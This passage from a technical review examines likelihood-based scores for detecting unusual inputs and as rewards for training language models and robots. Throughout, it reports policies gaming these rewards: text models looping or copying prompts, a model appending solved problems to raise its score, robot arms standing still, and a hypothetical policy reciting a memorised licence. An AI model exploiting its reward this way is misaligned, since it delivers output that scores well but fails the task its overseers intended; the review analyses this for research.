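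Complexity also explains the effect of the added noise. The change in variance implies noise with a standard deviation of about 1.6 brightness levels out of 256. Because random noise is unpredictable, any model needs an average of at least 2.7 bits per value to encode images with that much noise. Glow needs only 2.39 bits per value for the clean images of house numbers.

The high likelihood that models give simple images doesn't come from those images being common in the training data. Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by likelihood, then retrained each model on only the 10% of training images it had rated least likely, which were the most complex. The new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.80 to 1.00. When trained on a single complex image, Glow and iGPT, a model that predicts pixels in sequence, still produced rankings that correlated with the old ones at 0.84 to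 0.96. For PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, the correlation dropped to 0.13, and the model instead gave higher likelihoods to images that looked superficially like its training image. A likelihood ranking that barely changes when the training data shrink to one picture can't be a good measure of how common each picture was in the data.

Lu and colleagues don't claim to know why this happens. Glow's ranking before training correlated at 0.48 with its ranking after training, while the correlation for iGPT and PixelCNN++ was close to zero. So some of the bias is built into Glow's design, but the other two models acquire it in training.

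### Local patterns, thin regions and model error

One possible reason is that image models mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate. Smooth areas and clean edges occur in almost all images, so a model that has learned to predict them in photographs of dogs can predict them in house numbers too. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work by Kirichenko, Schirrmeister and their colleagues, who found that normalising flows concentrate on such local details. This helps explain why house numbers in particular score well, but it may not explain the full pattern, since Lu and colleagues also found it in models with quite different designs.

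Kamkari and colleagues ask how a model can give images a high density and yet never generate them. Their answer is that simple images vary in fewer directions than complex ones, so the model can pile up density in an extremely thin region around them. They illustrate this with a model made of two Gaussian clouds in three dimensions. The familiar cloud has a wide spread σ in two directions and a tiny spread ε in the third. The unfamiliar cloud has the wide spread in only one direction and contains a tiny share δ of the probability. The ratio of the densities at their centres is

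p(unfamiliar) / p(familiar) ≈ δ·σ/ε.

If δ is one in a million and ε is a billionth of σ, the density at the unfamiliar centre is 1,000 times that at the familiar one, although only one sample in a million comes from the unfamiliar cloud. Images can differ in many more directions. If the unfamiliar cloud is narrower in k directions, the ratio becomes δ·(σ/ε)^k, so being half as wide in a hundred directions would multiply the density by 2^100, or about 10^30.

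This also explains the asymmetry. A model trained on simple images can't give high density to complex ones across all the directions they vary in, because their total probability would then be large and the model would generate them.

Whether any of this counts as model error depends on the true density of house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs. If no photograph in the CIFAR-10 distribution could look like a house number, that density is zero, and a model that assigns house numbers a high density is wrong. Kamkari and colleagues attribute a view like this to Zhang and colleagues (2021), who blamed poor model fit. Kamkari and colleagues object that the unfamiliar images also score higher than images the model itself generates. That comparison doesn't involve the true distribution, so it shows that the unfamiliar images are atypical for the model. But the model could still be wrong, because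 it may assign high density to a thin region where the true density is zero, an error that maximum likelihood training barely penalizes.

*Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) gives a clear example of model error. Flows usually map images to a single Gaussian cloud of noise, but real data often fall into separate clusters. Stretching one cloud to cover two clusters leaves probability density in the gap between them. In a two-dimensional test, a flow with one cloud gave points in the gap an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not much below the −3.25 of the training data. With two starting clouds, the average in the gap fell to −40.11.

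The same change worked on small subsets of real images. With Glow trained on trousers and sneakers from FashionMNIST, it raised the negative log-likelihood of handwritten digits from 1,372 to 2,680. But an ordinary model trained on trousers alone or sneakers alone still rated the digits too highly, so gaps between clusters are only part of the problem.

Better models don't reliably help either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared flows of several sizes trained on faces and found no strong link between how well a flow modelled faces and how well it detected CIFAR-10 images.

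### A perfect density still depends on the encoding

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem would remain if a model had no error at all. If a reversible function f re-encodes each input, the density becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det f′(x)|,

where the denominator measures how much f stretches space near x. The re-encoded input contains exactly the same information, but its density has changed.

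Changing how brightness is encoded can shift an image's log-density by as much as the effects that researchers are trying to explain. Suppose a new file format spaces the darker brightness values twice as far apart as before and leaves the brighter ones alone. The log-density of an image made only of dark values falls by 3,072 × ln 2, or about 2,130 nats, while that of an all-bright image stays the same. This drop is nearly as large as the gap between house numbers and photographs, even though the new format doesn't make dark pictures abnormal.

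Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, inputs can be reversibly re-encoded so that their densities follow any chosen ranking. Another encoding gives every input the same density, so density can't separate normal inputs from abnormal ones. They also show that fixing the overall distribution in advance, for example as a standard Gaussian, doesn't help, because a re-encoding can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal input without changing that distribution.

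They concede that practitioners rarely choose an encoding to mislead a detector. But ordinary pixel values also depend on choices about cameras, image processing and file formats, and nobody made those choices to make density match human ideas of what is unusual. In one of their examples, almost all pixels are shades of black, roughly one in a thousand is white and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels, but a detector with the exact density flags only the grey ones. The white pixels are packed into such a small range of colour values that their density is as high as that of the black ones.

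Density is therefore informative only given an assumption about what abnormal inputs look like. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that likelihood is the best possible detector if abnormal inputs are uniformly distributed. But whether inputs are uniform depends on how they are encoded, and images with uniformly distributed pixel values look like static, unlike pictures of house numbers.

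### Testing the repairs

An obvious repair is to flag unfamiliar images that score too high as well as those that score too low. Nalisnick and colleagues' 2019 typicality test does this for batches of images. It estimates the model's entropy from the average negative log-likelihood of the training images, then flags a batch whose average is too far from that estimate in either direction. The test uses held-out images to set the threshold so that it should wrongly flag about 1% of familiar batches. The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches it caught when the model was Glow.

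| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | 2 per batch | 10 per batch | 25 per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test can't work when unfamiliar images happen to have the right average likelihood. Glow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 images nearly the same likelihoods as faces, and the CIFAR-10 average was closer to the estimated entropy than the average for new faces. With PixelCNN trained on images of clothing, the test caught only 1% of batches of printed letters, whatever the batch size. Nalisnick and colleagues consider this overlap a more basic limitation than the one they had reported the year before.

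A reward has to score outputs one at a time, and the two-sided test is weaker on single outputs. Researchers usually report single-image detection as an AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Serrà and colleagues found that a two-sided test for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.845, but lowered it on celebrity faces from 0.621 to 0.458, which is worse than guessing.

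A policy could also pass the two-sided test by combining very likely and very unlikely content in one image, as with text that is half loop and half random tokens. Based on the figures for Glow, an image that is 81% flat grey and 19% random noise would average about 3.46 bits per value, the same as a real photograph, if the model scores the two areas roughly independently.

Serrà and colleagues' own repair subtracts the image's complexity:

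S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the compressed size in bits, both terms are divided by the number of brightness values, and a higher S means a stranger image. A compressor gives short codes to inputs it treats as probable, so S compares the trained model with a general-purpose one. With Glow and FLIF, a modern image compressor, the AUROC on house numbers rose to 0.950 and on celebrity faces to 0.863. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10, it reached only 0.736. The choice of compressor matters a great deal. For handwritten digits under a model of clothing, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

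Ren and colleagues (2019) used a likelihood ratio in which the comparison model is trained on randomly altered copies of the training images. The alterations spoil the content but keep the background, so dividing by the comparison model's likelihood should cancel the background's contribution. They reported an AUROC of 0.912 on house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh favour ratios because re-encoding multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels, though someone still has to decide what the comparison model should represent.

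Kamkari and colleagues retested these methods using one normalising flow per training set, and included the easy direction that most studies leave out. Their own method flags an image as unfamiliar if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but the model's density around it extends in unusually few directions.

| AUROC | CIFAR-10 model, SVHN | CIFAR-10 model, faces | SVHN model, CIFAR-10 | SVHN model, faces |
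|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 | 0.639 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 | 0.099 |
| Likelihood and local dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 | 0.996 |

The complexity correction and the likelihood ratio both did much worse than plain likelihood for the model trained on house numbers. They seem to have been fitted to the well-known failures. Lu and colleagues reach a similar view of the complexity correction, because Glow's corrected scores still ranked CIFAR-10 images almost exactly from simple to complex. Kamkari and colleagues' method looks better, but its figures use the best pair of thresholds for each test, so it could hardly do worse than likelihood alone. It still did poorly at telling faces from CIFAR-10 photographs.

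Newer methods rely less on the likelihood itself. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) find that when a flow converts unfamiliar images into noise, the noise is highly unusual in ways the likelihood does not measure. They report a test that works on single images and is not biased towards simple ones. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) disturbs each input more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of familiar images, which lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar ones. The method still works when the flow receives only meaningless noise in place of the image, which suggests that detection depends mostly on the comparison with stored images.

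### What carries over to text

A text has a probability rather than a density, which removes some of these problems. Reversibly relabelling the tokens leaves every probability unchanged, so Le Lan and Dinh's construction doesn't apply directly. They point out that arbitrary choices still matter, such as how to split text into tokens and which outputs to count as the same. Suppose people give two answers equally often, but the first has a single wording and the second has 1,000 equally common wordings. Each wording of the second answer is then 1,000 times less probable than the first answer's wording, a penalty of 6.9 nats that is unrelated to how acceptable the answer is.

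Using probabilities also limits how misleading a score can be. A text that appears once in a trillion samples has a probability of one in a trillion, whereas an image region that contains one sample in a trillion can have any density. This limit helps little with long texts, because any one good passage is far less probable than one in a trillion.

The house-number result doesn't depend on densities either. Nalisnick and colleagues' PixelCNN treats each brightness value as one of a fixed set of categories, as a language model treats tokens, and it also gave the house numbers higher probability. Language models probably also tend to give simple inputs high probability. Lu and colleagues say that this tendency appears in text as repetitive, nearly meaningless strings. They report no experiment on text, but the loops that searches find in language models fit that description.

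The repairs have counterparts in text, with similar weaknesses. SLOR is a likelihood ratio whose comparison model uses only word frequencies, so it rewards the repetition of rare words. A complexity correction would penalise loops, because they compress well, but using it as a reward would favour text that the language model predicts easily and that the compressor can't shrink much. For instance, if the model has memorised a standard software licence, it gives each word a probability close to one, while a general-purpose compressor needs many bits to encode it. A policy trained on the corrected score could earn a high reward by reciting the licence in reply to every prompt.

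## Training a language model to maximise log-likelihood

Most of the evidence on text so far comes from searching a model for its most probable outputs, or from asking people to rate outputs it had already produced. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* by training a language model on a likelihood reward and looking at what it wrote.

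### Articles that repeat their own opening

They used Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta with seven billion parameters. They split passages from Wikipedia into a prompt of 64 tokens and a human continuation of up to 320. The policy started as a copy of Llama 2 and wrote its own continuation x of each prompt c. A frozen copy of the original model then supplied the reward, which was the average log-likelihood per token:

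r(x) = (1/|x|) · log p(x | c),

where |x| is the number of tokens in the continuation. (The formula printed in the paper has a minus sign and gives the probability of the prompt instead of the continuation. Both look like misprints, since the text describes maximising the likelihood of what the policy writes.) There was no KL penalty.

The trained policy's 300-token continuations had an average log-likelihood of −0.19 nats per token under the frozen model, compared with about −1.95 for the human continuations. These averages correspond to a typical token probability of about 0.83 for the policy and 0.14 for the human writers. Over 300 tokens, the policy's total log-likelihood is more than 500 nats higher.

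The policy's text was repetitive and unnatural. One prompt describes the Alexander Briggs House, a stone house in Illinois, and breaks off at the words "The house's design". The policy continued with "was inspired by the Alexander Briggs House", then copied the prompt from the beginning, completed it the same way and started again. Another prompt quotes one writer of a television episode calling it the "most genre" of the series, and stops before his co-writer's description. The policy added "most classic" and went back to the start of the prompt. It did the same with a third prompt, about a court case over ambulances.

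Copying the prompt lets the policy start a loop with especially little loss of reward. The first copy of a repeated passage usually has the lowest log-likelihood, but here the prompt serves as the first copy, and the reward doesn't count the prompt's tokens. The policy only has to finish one sentence predictably before it can begin repeating.

To measure naturalness, Rita and colleagues showed a larger chat model, Llama 2 70B, a human-written article followed by a second article, and asked whether a human had also written the second. It answered yes for 1% of the trained policy's articles, 20% of ordinary samples from the original model and 73% of human articles. The researchers warn that these scores depend heavily on the wording of the question and are mainly useful for detecting extreme cases, but the trained policy's score is low enough to count as one.

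Greedy search on the original model appears to have done almost as badly, with an average of −0.26 nats per token and a naturalness score of 0.03. Reinforcement learning therefore had much the same effect as searching for probable text, only slightly stronger. This supports using the search experiments as a guide to what a likelihood reward would produce.

### Why ordinary samples become less likely

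Samples from the original model, by contrast, were less likely than human text. They averaged −2.28 nats per token, and the average fell as the text got longer, which did not happen with human text under the same model. Training the model further on the human continuations by maximum likelihood (supervised fine-tuning) barely reduced this drift.

The usual explanation is exposure bias. During maximum likelihood training, the model predicts each token from a context that a person wrote. When it generates text, the context increasingly consists of its own output. Eventually it samples a token that a person would not have written there. The context is then slightly unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next prediction less certain and another odd token more likely. Further fine-tuning on human text does little about this because the model still trains only on contexts that people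 wrote.

A small risk of error at each token adds up over a long text. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of derailing the text for good, 26% of texts will have gone wrong after 300 tokens and 63% after 1,000.

GPT-2 drifts too. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that its perplexity was 23.7 on human text but 61.2 on its own long generations, a difference of about 0.95 nats per token. They also proved that, in the worst case, a model very close to the true distribution at each step can still generate text with a very different entropy.

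Increasing model size does surprisingly little to close the gap between a model's entropy on its own text and its average negative log-likelihood on human text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured this gap in models of up to 72 billion parameters. For Wikipedia articles and stories, the gap was about the same at every size in the Llama 2 family. In the newer Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, it shrank roughly as size to the power −0.13, so a model ten times larger would still have about three-quarters of the gap.

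They offer a simple theory of why progress is so slow. Suppose a model derails whenever it generates something it saw only once in training. If the frequency of items falls with their rank as 1/rank^α, the chance of producing such an item shrinks with the amount of training data m as

m^(1/α − 1).

A thousand times more data would cut the chance to a tenth for computer code, where the measured α is 1.5, but would only halve it for stories, where α is about 1.1. This is because a larger collection of prose keeps adding new rare items. The measured gaps fit this pattern, but with only three datasets the fit is suggestive at best.

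Researchers disagree more about whether the drift does much harm. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, compared a model's continuations of human-written openings with its continuations of its own openings. The model did worse with its own openings, but only to a limited extent, and the damage didn't seem to grow as the text went on. By contrast, *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) reports that human ratings of a model trained by maximum likelihood dropped markedly for long outputs, while its loss on human text hardly varied with length. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) treats the problem as compounding errors in behavioural cloning, and argues that perplexity on human text can't detect it. The fall in likelihood seems well established, but its effect on quality probably depends on the model and the task.

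A likelihood reward addresses exposure bias because it trains the policy on contexts that the policy itself wrote. Rita and colleagues' policy still averaged a log-likelihood of −0.19 on texts of up to 700 tokens, but it avoided writing text that was too improbable only because it had learned to write text that was far too probable.

### Matching the human score

Rita and colleagues' repair keeps the likelihood score and changes the goal. Write s(x) for the average log-likelihood per token and h for the human continuation of the same prompt. The new reward is

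r(x) = −(s(x) − s(h))².

This reward is highest, at zero, when the policy's text is exactly as likely as the human text, so the policy gains nothing by exceeding the human score. If the human continuation scores −1.95, a loop that scores −0.19 now gets a reward of −3.1, while an ordinary sample that scores −2.28 gets −0.11.

The table gives the results for texts of up to 700 tokens.

| Text | Log-likelihood per token | Naturalness |
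|---|---|---|
| Human | −1.95 | 0.73 |
| Original model, plain sampling | −2.28 | 0.20 |
| Trained to maximise likelihood | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| Trained to match the human score | −1.94 | 0.33 |
| Original model, best decoding settings | −1.96 | 0.33 |

The repaired policy came within 1% of the human likelihood and stayed there at lengths well beyond those it had trained on. Naturalness rose from 0.20 to 0.33 (the main text gives 0.32), which closed only about a quarter of the gap to human text.

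The last row makes the repair look less impressive as a way of learning to write like a person, because slightly lowering the temperature or using nucleus sampling gives the same scores without reinforcement learning. Rita and colleagues acknowledge the similarity, and point out that their method needs no tuning for each model because the human examples set the target.

There is a mathematical reason to expect the two to be similar. Among policies whose average log-likelihood equals the human figure, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model also has the most entropy. As with an entropy bonus, that policy is proportional to p^(1/β) for some β. Braverman and colleagues prove that when the exponent is chosen to best predict human text, the adjusted model's samples have exactly the same average log-likelihood under the original model as human text does. So if the policy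 moves no further from the original model than it must to match the human figure, the result is a form of temperature adjustment applied to whole texts instead of single tokens.

Cao, Valiant and Liang found that lowering the temperature at each token brought the model's entropy down to the right level but made the model worse at predicting human text, which they interpret as a loss of diversity. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a language model into an assistant, had the same two effects. Lowering the temperature over whole texts instead would avoid this loss, but computing it exactly requires summing over every possible text.

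### Many texts with the same score

Many unnatural texts also average −1.95 nats per token, and the repaired reward scores them as highly as good ones. The half-looped, half-random text described earlier could reach that average if mixed in the right proportions. Rita and colleagues' samples are much better than that, but still contain errors that the score doesn't detect. In the repaired policy's article, the Briggs House has hosted "intra-national amateur fencing championship matches", and Briggs himself is a member of the county's historic register. The continuation about the television episode places Matthew Hopkins, an English witch-hunter, at the Salem witch trials, which took place decades after his death.

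For long texts, the score is even less informative about content. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings that long samples from the same model tend to have similar scores if they are the same length, whatever they are about. A matched score over 300 tokens therefore mostly indicates that the text has about the right amount of randomness.

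Another experiment in Rita and colleagues' paper shows that a model's text can match human text on one number and still differ greatly from it. The researchers trained a model to summarise Reddit posts so that its average score matched that of human summaries, using a reward model trained on human preferences instead of the likelihood score. The model's summaries averaged 4.17, almost the same as the 4.14 for human summaries, but they were 138 tokens long on average and the human ones 40. When the researchers added length as a second number to match, the average length dropped to 39 tokens. This worked because they had noticed the problem and could measure it, but nobody has a complete list of the properties that make text natural.

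The squared gap also favours uniform scores, so perfect imitation is not the best strategy under this reward. Suppose people's continuations of a prompt have scores with mean μ and variance σ². A policy whose texts all score exactly μ has an expected penalty of σ², because the human example still varies, while a policy that writes just as people do has an expected penalty of 2σ², because both scores vary independently. Training doesn't seem to have made scores uniform in the Wikipedia experiment, where the spread of the policy's scores stayed close to the human spread.

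The repair also needs a human continuation for every training prompt. Wikipedia provides these, but a likelihood reward was attractive partly because it could score outputs where no human example exists. Rita and colleagues suggest training a separate model to predict the score a human example would get, but leave this to future work. Such a model could extend the method to new prompts, though errors in its predictions would shift the target score.

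### Attempts on later models

Nobody seems to have repeated the Wikipedia experiment on a newer model with a frozen scorer. The closest results come from mathematics. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for the log-probability of their own solutions, without checking the answers. When the reward was the summed log-probability, Qwen2.5-3B's solutions quickly got shorter and its accuracy collapsed. When it was the average per token, Qwen2.5-1.5B's solutions got longer and longer, and its accuracy also fell. These are the two length biases that the arithmetic predicts. Their standard set-up included a KL penalty of weight 0.005, which was evidently too weak to prevent either bias.

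The probabilities in these runs came from the policy itself, which changed during training, so the rewards were not quite likelihood rewards in the sense used here. Mittal and colleagues' run with a frozen scorer, described earlier, also failed by stopping too soon when the reward was a sum.

Zhao and colleagues had more success with a reward they call self-certainty, which measures how far the model's prediction for each token is from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. This reward depends on how confident the predictions are, not directly on whether the policy chose the likely token. When the current policy supplied the score, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on a set of 500 problems rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% it reached when rewarded for correct answers. When a frozen copy of the original model supplied the score, the policy began adding a second, already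 solved problem to its answers after about 100 updates, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a scorer that changes with the policy prevents this kind of exploitation. That can't be the whole explanation, since their log-probability rewards also came from the current policy and failed anyway. The remedy also wouldn't work for someone who wants to reward human-like behaviour, because a scorer that keeps changing to follow the policy soon stops being a model of what people write.

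## Video prediction as a reward for robots and game players

A model trained on recordings of skilled behaviour can reward a robot arm or game character by scoring how likely each frame of video of its movement is. The best-known test of this reward is VIPER (Video Prediction Rewards), which Escontrela and colleagues introduced in 2023. VIPER trained agents to walk, play Atari games and handle objects without any reward for the task itself. It worked only after several fixes, two of which dealt with agents that could score well by barely moving.

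VIPER's imitation models were trained on demonstrations by machines, not people. For the walking tasks and the Atari games, the demonstrations came from agents that the researchers had already trained on the task's own reward. For the robot arms, they came from a motion planner, a program that computes a path to the goal from full knowledge of where everything is. Such demonstrations probably vary less than recordings of people would, so the results are weak evidence of how well the reward would work with human demonstrations.

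### From recorded frames to a reward

VIPER first compresses each frame into a small grid of codes from a fixed vocabulary, which makes a frame rather like a short text. A transformer called VideoGPT then learns by maximum likelihood to predict the codes of the next frame from those of earlier frames. The researchers freeze both parts. Each time the agent acts and the environment returns a new frame, the reward is

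r = log p(next frame | earlier frames) + β·b,

where b is an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar states and β is its weight. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on this sum. The formula contains no actions, so the demonstrations can be plain video.

VIPER's codes come from a finite set, so it avoids the re-encoding problem that affects densities, but it still shares the tendency of image models to favour simple inputs.

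### Results on 28 tasks

Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (simulated bodies that walk, balance or swing), seven Atari games and six tasks for a simulated robot arm. They compared it with agents trained on the real task reward and Adversarial Motion Priors, a method that rewards an agent for fooling a discriminator. They report the scores as learning curves, without a table of final figures.

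Overall, VIPER performed almost as well as training on the task reward and better than the adversarial method. It could outperform the task reward on the robot-arm tasks, where that reward comes only on success and gives an agent little to learn from before then. The video model also gave useful rewards for a combination of arm and task that was not in its training videos.

Later users have had less success with VIPER's reward alone. *Overcoming Knowledge Barriers* (Zhang, Becker-Ehmck et al., 2024) used it to guide an agent in situations not covered by the only 10 demonstrations available for each control task. Adding this reward helped, but it could not reliably teach good behaviour unless the agent also learned to imitate the demonstrations directly.

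### Why standing still scores well

When Escontrela and colleagues trained the video model at the full frame rate, the robot arms barely moved. An arm moves so little between consecutive frames that "the same as before" is nearly always a good prediction, so the model assigned a high likelihood to standing still. They fixed this by keeping only some of the frames, so that a moving arm visibly changed position from one frame to the next.

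A toy calculation shows why this works. Suppose a model predicts only whether the arm has visibly moved since the last frame it saw, and the demonstrators' arm visibly moves in 10% of frames, independently each time. If the model sees only every eighth frame, the chance of no visible movement falls from 90% to 0.9⁸, or 43%. The table gives the average log-likelihood per scored frame, in nats.

| Behaviour | Every frame | Every eighth frame |
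|---|---|---|
| Never moves | −0.11 | −0.84 |
| Moves as often as the demonstrators | −0.33 | −0.68 |
| Has moved every time the model looks | −2.30 | −0.56 |

At the full frame rate, the motionless arm scores higher than the demonstrators. At the lower rate it scores lower than they do, but an arm that never pauses scores best. Dropping frames has changed which behaviour is the mode, and the new mode happens to be more useful, though it is still not what the demonstrators do.

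The number of earlier frames in the model's input matters for a similar reason. With no earlier frames, the reward depends on one frame at a time, and a single frame doesn't show whether a walker in mid-stride is moving or frozen. The agent can therefore find one highly probable pose and hold it. When the input includes the preceding frames, the frozen pose becomes improbable, because in the demonstrations a leg in that position is about to come down.

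A robot standing still is like a language model stuck in a loop, and video models can also repeat themselves when they generate. *RLVR-World* (2025) found a repetition rate of 48.6% in predictions from a model trained by likelihood, which fell to 9.9% after training on measures of how well the predicted video matched the real one. *PAVXploreRL* (2026) rewards a video generator partly for agreeing with another model's predictions, and reports that this tends to favour static scenes. To counter this, it adds a term that favours videos unlike the static scene the other model predicts when the robot does nothing.

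### An exploration bonus in place of entropy

The behaviour of Escontrela and colleagues' agents collapsed without the exploration bonus, as the theory predicts when likelihood is rewarded without entropy. The theory calls for adding the entropy of the agent's own videos, with a weight of one. Computing that entropy requires the probability of each video under the agent's current behaviour, which VIPER does not model.

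The bonus measures novelty instead. One common version, Plan2Explore, trains several models to predict what happens next and rewards the agent when their predictions disagree. Another, random network distillation, trains a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network and rewards the agent when the copy is poor, mostly on unfamiliar frames. Both discourage the agent from repeating itself, as entropy does.

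Novelty bonuses differ from an entropy bonus once the states become familiar. Suppose the demonstrators choose equally often between two routes, and the agent has tried both thousands of times but now takes one of them 99% of the time. An entropy term gives the other route a bonus of −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, for as long as the agent takes it only 1% of the time. A novelty bonus is close to zero for both routes because neither is new, so the agent learns to favor whichever route has a slightly higher probability under the model. Novelty is also measured in arbitrary units, so the right value of β isn't known in advance.

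The effect of the bonus varies by task. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) extends VIPER and tests the extension without the bonus. Performance improved on some tasks and fell sharply on others, including running with a simulated cheetah. In most tasks, *Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the bonus 95% of the weight and a reward learned from video 5%. It omits the bonus in a task where a robot hand turns a pen, because the bonus could lead the hand to drop the pen, a novel outcome that the demonstrators' distribution gives no reason to seek.

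A method that predates VIPER includes the missing term. Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, train a second model on the agent's own recent behaviour and use the reward

r = log p_demonstrator(next | previous) − log p_agent(next | previous).

If both models are accurate, the sum of these rewards, averaged over the agent's behaviour, is minus the KL divergence from agent to demonstrator. The method performed about as well as a strong adversarial method on the DeepMind Control Suite, and better when the observations included irrelevant features. However, the agents learned from measurements of the body's state instead of images, and the second model has to be updated as the agent changes.

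The second term also helps with a limitation that Escontrela and colleagues acknowledge, that an agent may seek out states that are easy for the video model to predict. Suppose a die appears in a game. Even a perfect model gives each face a probability of one in six, so a demonstrator and a perfect imitator both lose 1.8 nats there, and an agent rewarded for likelihood alone does better by avoiding the die. In Jaegle and colleagues' formula, both models give the face one in six, so the terms cancel and the agent has no reason to avoid the die. Plan2Explore's bonus would not make up the loss, because once its models have all learned the odds, their predictions no longer differ.

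### A scoreboard, a thicker body and a moved camera

The failure in Pong had a different cause. The demonstrators never let the opponent score, so the opponent had zero points in every training video. When a learning agent conceded its first point, the scoreboard showed a score that the video model had not been trained on. The reward became noisy and the agent played more erratically, even though the best way to play had not changed. Escontrela and colleagues masked the scoreboard in the videos, which made training more stable.

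An out-of-distribution input caused the problem here, and an entropy term would not have helped. The mask works because someone knew which pixels to hide, which is easy for a scoreboard but much harder for shadows, camera angles or the robot's own appearance.

Yang and colleagues tested changes in appearance. VIPER still did reasonably well when the demonstrators were orange and the learning agent was grey, but its performance fell sharply on three tasks in which the agent had a thicker body. To address this, they trained a second network to redraw the agent's frames in the demonstrators' style before the video model scores them. This method beat VIPER and two adversarial methods on most tasks. But the redrawing adds a source of error, and even a modest drop in redrawing quality made the agent fail completely at balancing a pole.

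Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, compared how much such changes and changes in behaviour affect VIPER's reward. They altered expert videos from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Shuffling the frames, which destroys the order of the task, lowered the reward by only about 10%. Shifting the camera changed it by 45% and heavy changes in lighting by 50%, although the robot was doing the same thing. In these tests, the reward depended more on camera position and lighting than on the order of the robot's actions.

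### Rewarding confidence instead of likelihood

Huang and colleagues noticed that VIPER's reward dropped for expert videos that were missing from its training data, even though the behaviour in them was just as good. They replaced VideoGPT with a diffusion model and changed what it measures. Their Diffusion Reward takes the recent frames, has the model generate a possible next frame, and estimates

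−H(p(· | recent frames)),

the negative entropy of the model's prediction. This is high when the model is confident about what comes next. The frame that actually comes next plays no part until it joins the recent frames for the following step.

The idea rests on the observation that the model makes more confident predictions after expert frames than after frames from random behaviour. The frames it generated had an average similarity to one another of 0.94 after expert frames and 0.83 after random behaviour, where 1 means identical.

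On seven MetaWorld tasks and three with a simulated hand, Diffusion Reward beat the best competing method by 38% and 35% respectively. All the methods also received a reward for completing the task. VIPER did worse than a novelty bonus alone, apparently because its log-likelihoods varied so much in scale that they overwhelmed the bonus. Rescaling them helped but did not close the gap. In a further test on two of the hand tasks, the diffusion model and the use of entropy both helped. But some of the gain came from randomness in the estimate, since performance fell when the researchers removed it.

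Rewarding confidence seems to make the preference for predictable states worse in principle, because predictability is now the whole reward. Results from other groups fit that worry. In Li and colleagues' tests, shuffling the frames changed Diffusion Reward by less than 1%. The supplement to *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained with Diffusion Reward scored 28 on a walking task, compared with 640 for the task's own reward. On a standing task, they scored 776, compared with 646. Two tasks prove little, but we would expect a reward for predictable scenes to help with standing and fail at walking.

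### Rewarding progress and movement

Many robot tasks have stages, and high likelihood at one stage gives an agent no reason to go on to the next. Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) found in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* that VIPER gave later stages lower rewards, so agents stopped making progress. Suppose reaching for a table leg scores −10 nats per frame and screwing it in scores −12. Over 100 frames, an agent that only reaches for the leg gets a total of −1,000, while one that spends half the frames screwing it in gets −1,100.

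Their own method, REDS, learns from demonstrations that people or programs have divided into stages, and gives higher rewards to later stages. On a real robot assembling furniture, agents completed an average of 1.10 stages before practice. After 150 practice attempts, the average was 1.25 with VIPER's reward and 2.45 with REDS. The researchers also compared each reward with the stage labels on new data. The distance they report for VIPER implies a correlation of about 0.01, so its reward carried practically no information about which stage the robot had reached.

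Li and colleagues' method, DiTaR, needs no stage labels. It first tries to separate the parts of a video that matter to the task from the rest, such as lighting, and then trains a model to predict only the relevant part. With e as the prediction error, the fit at time t is φ(t) = exp(−e(t)), and the reward is the change in fit over a short interval:

r(t) = φ(t) − φ(t − Δt).

A robot that stays in a predictable state gets no further reward, however well that state fits the model. When the researchers used φ itself as the reward, agents learned more slowly on most of the tasks they show.

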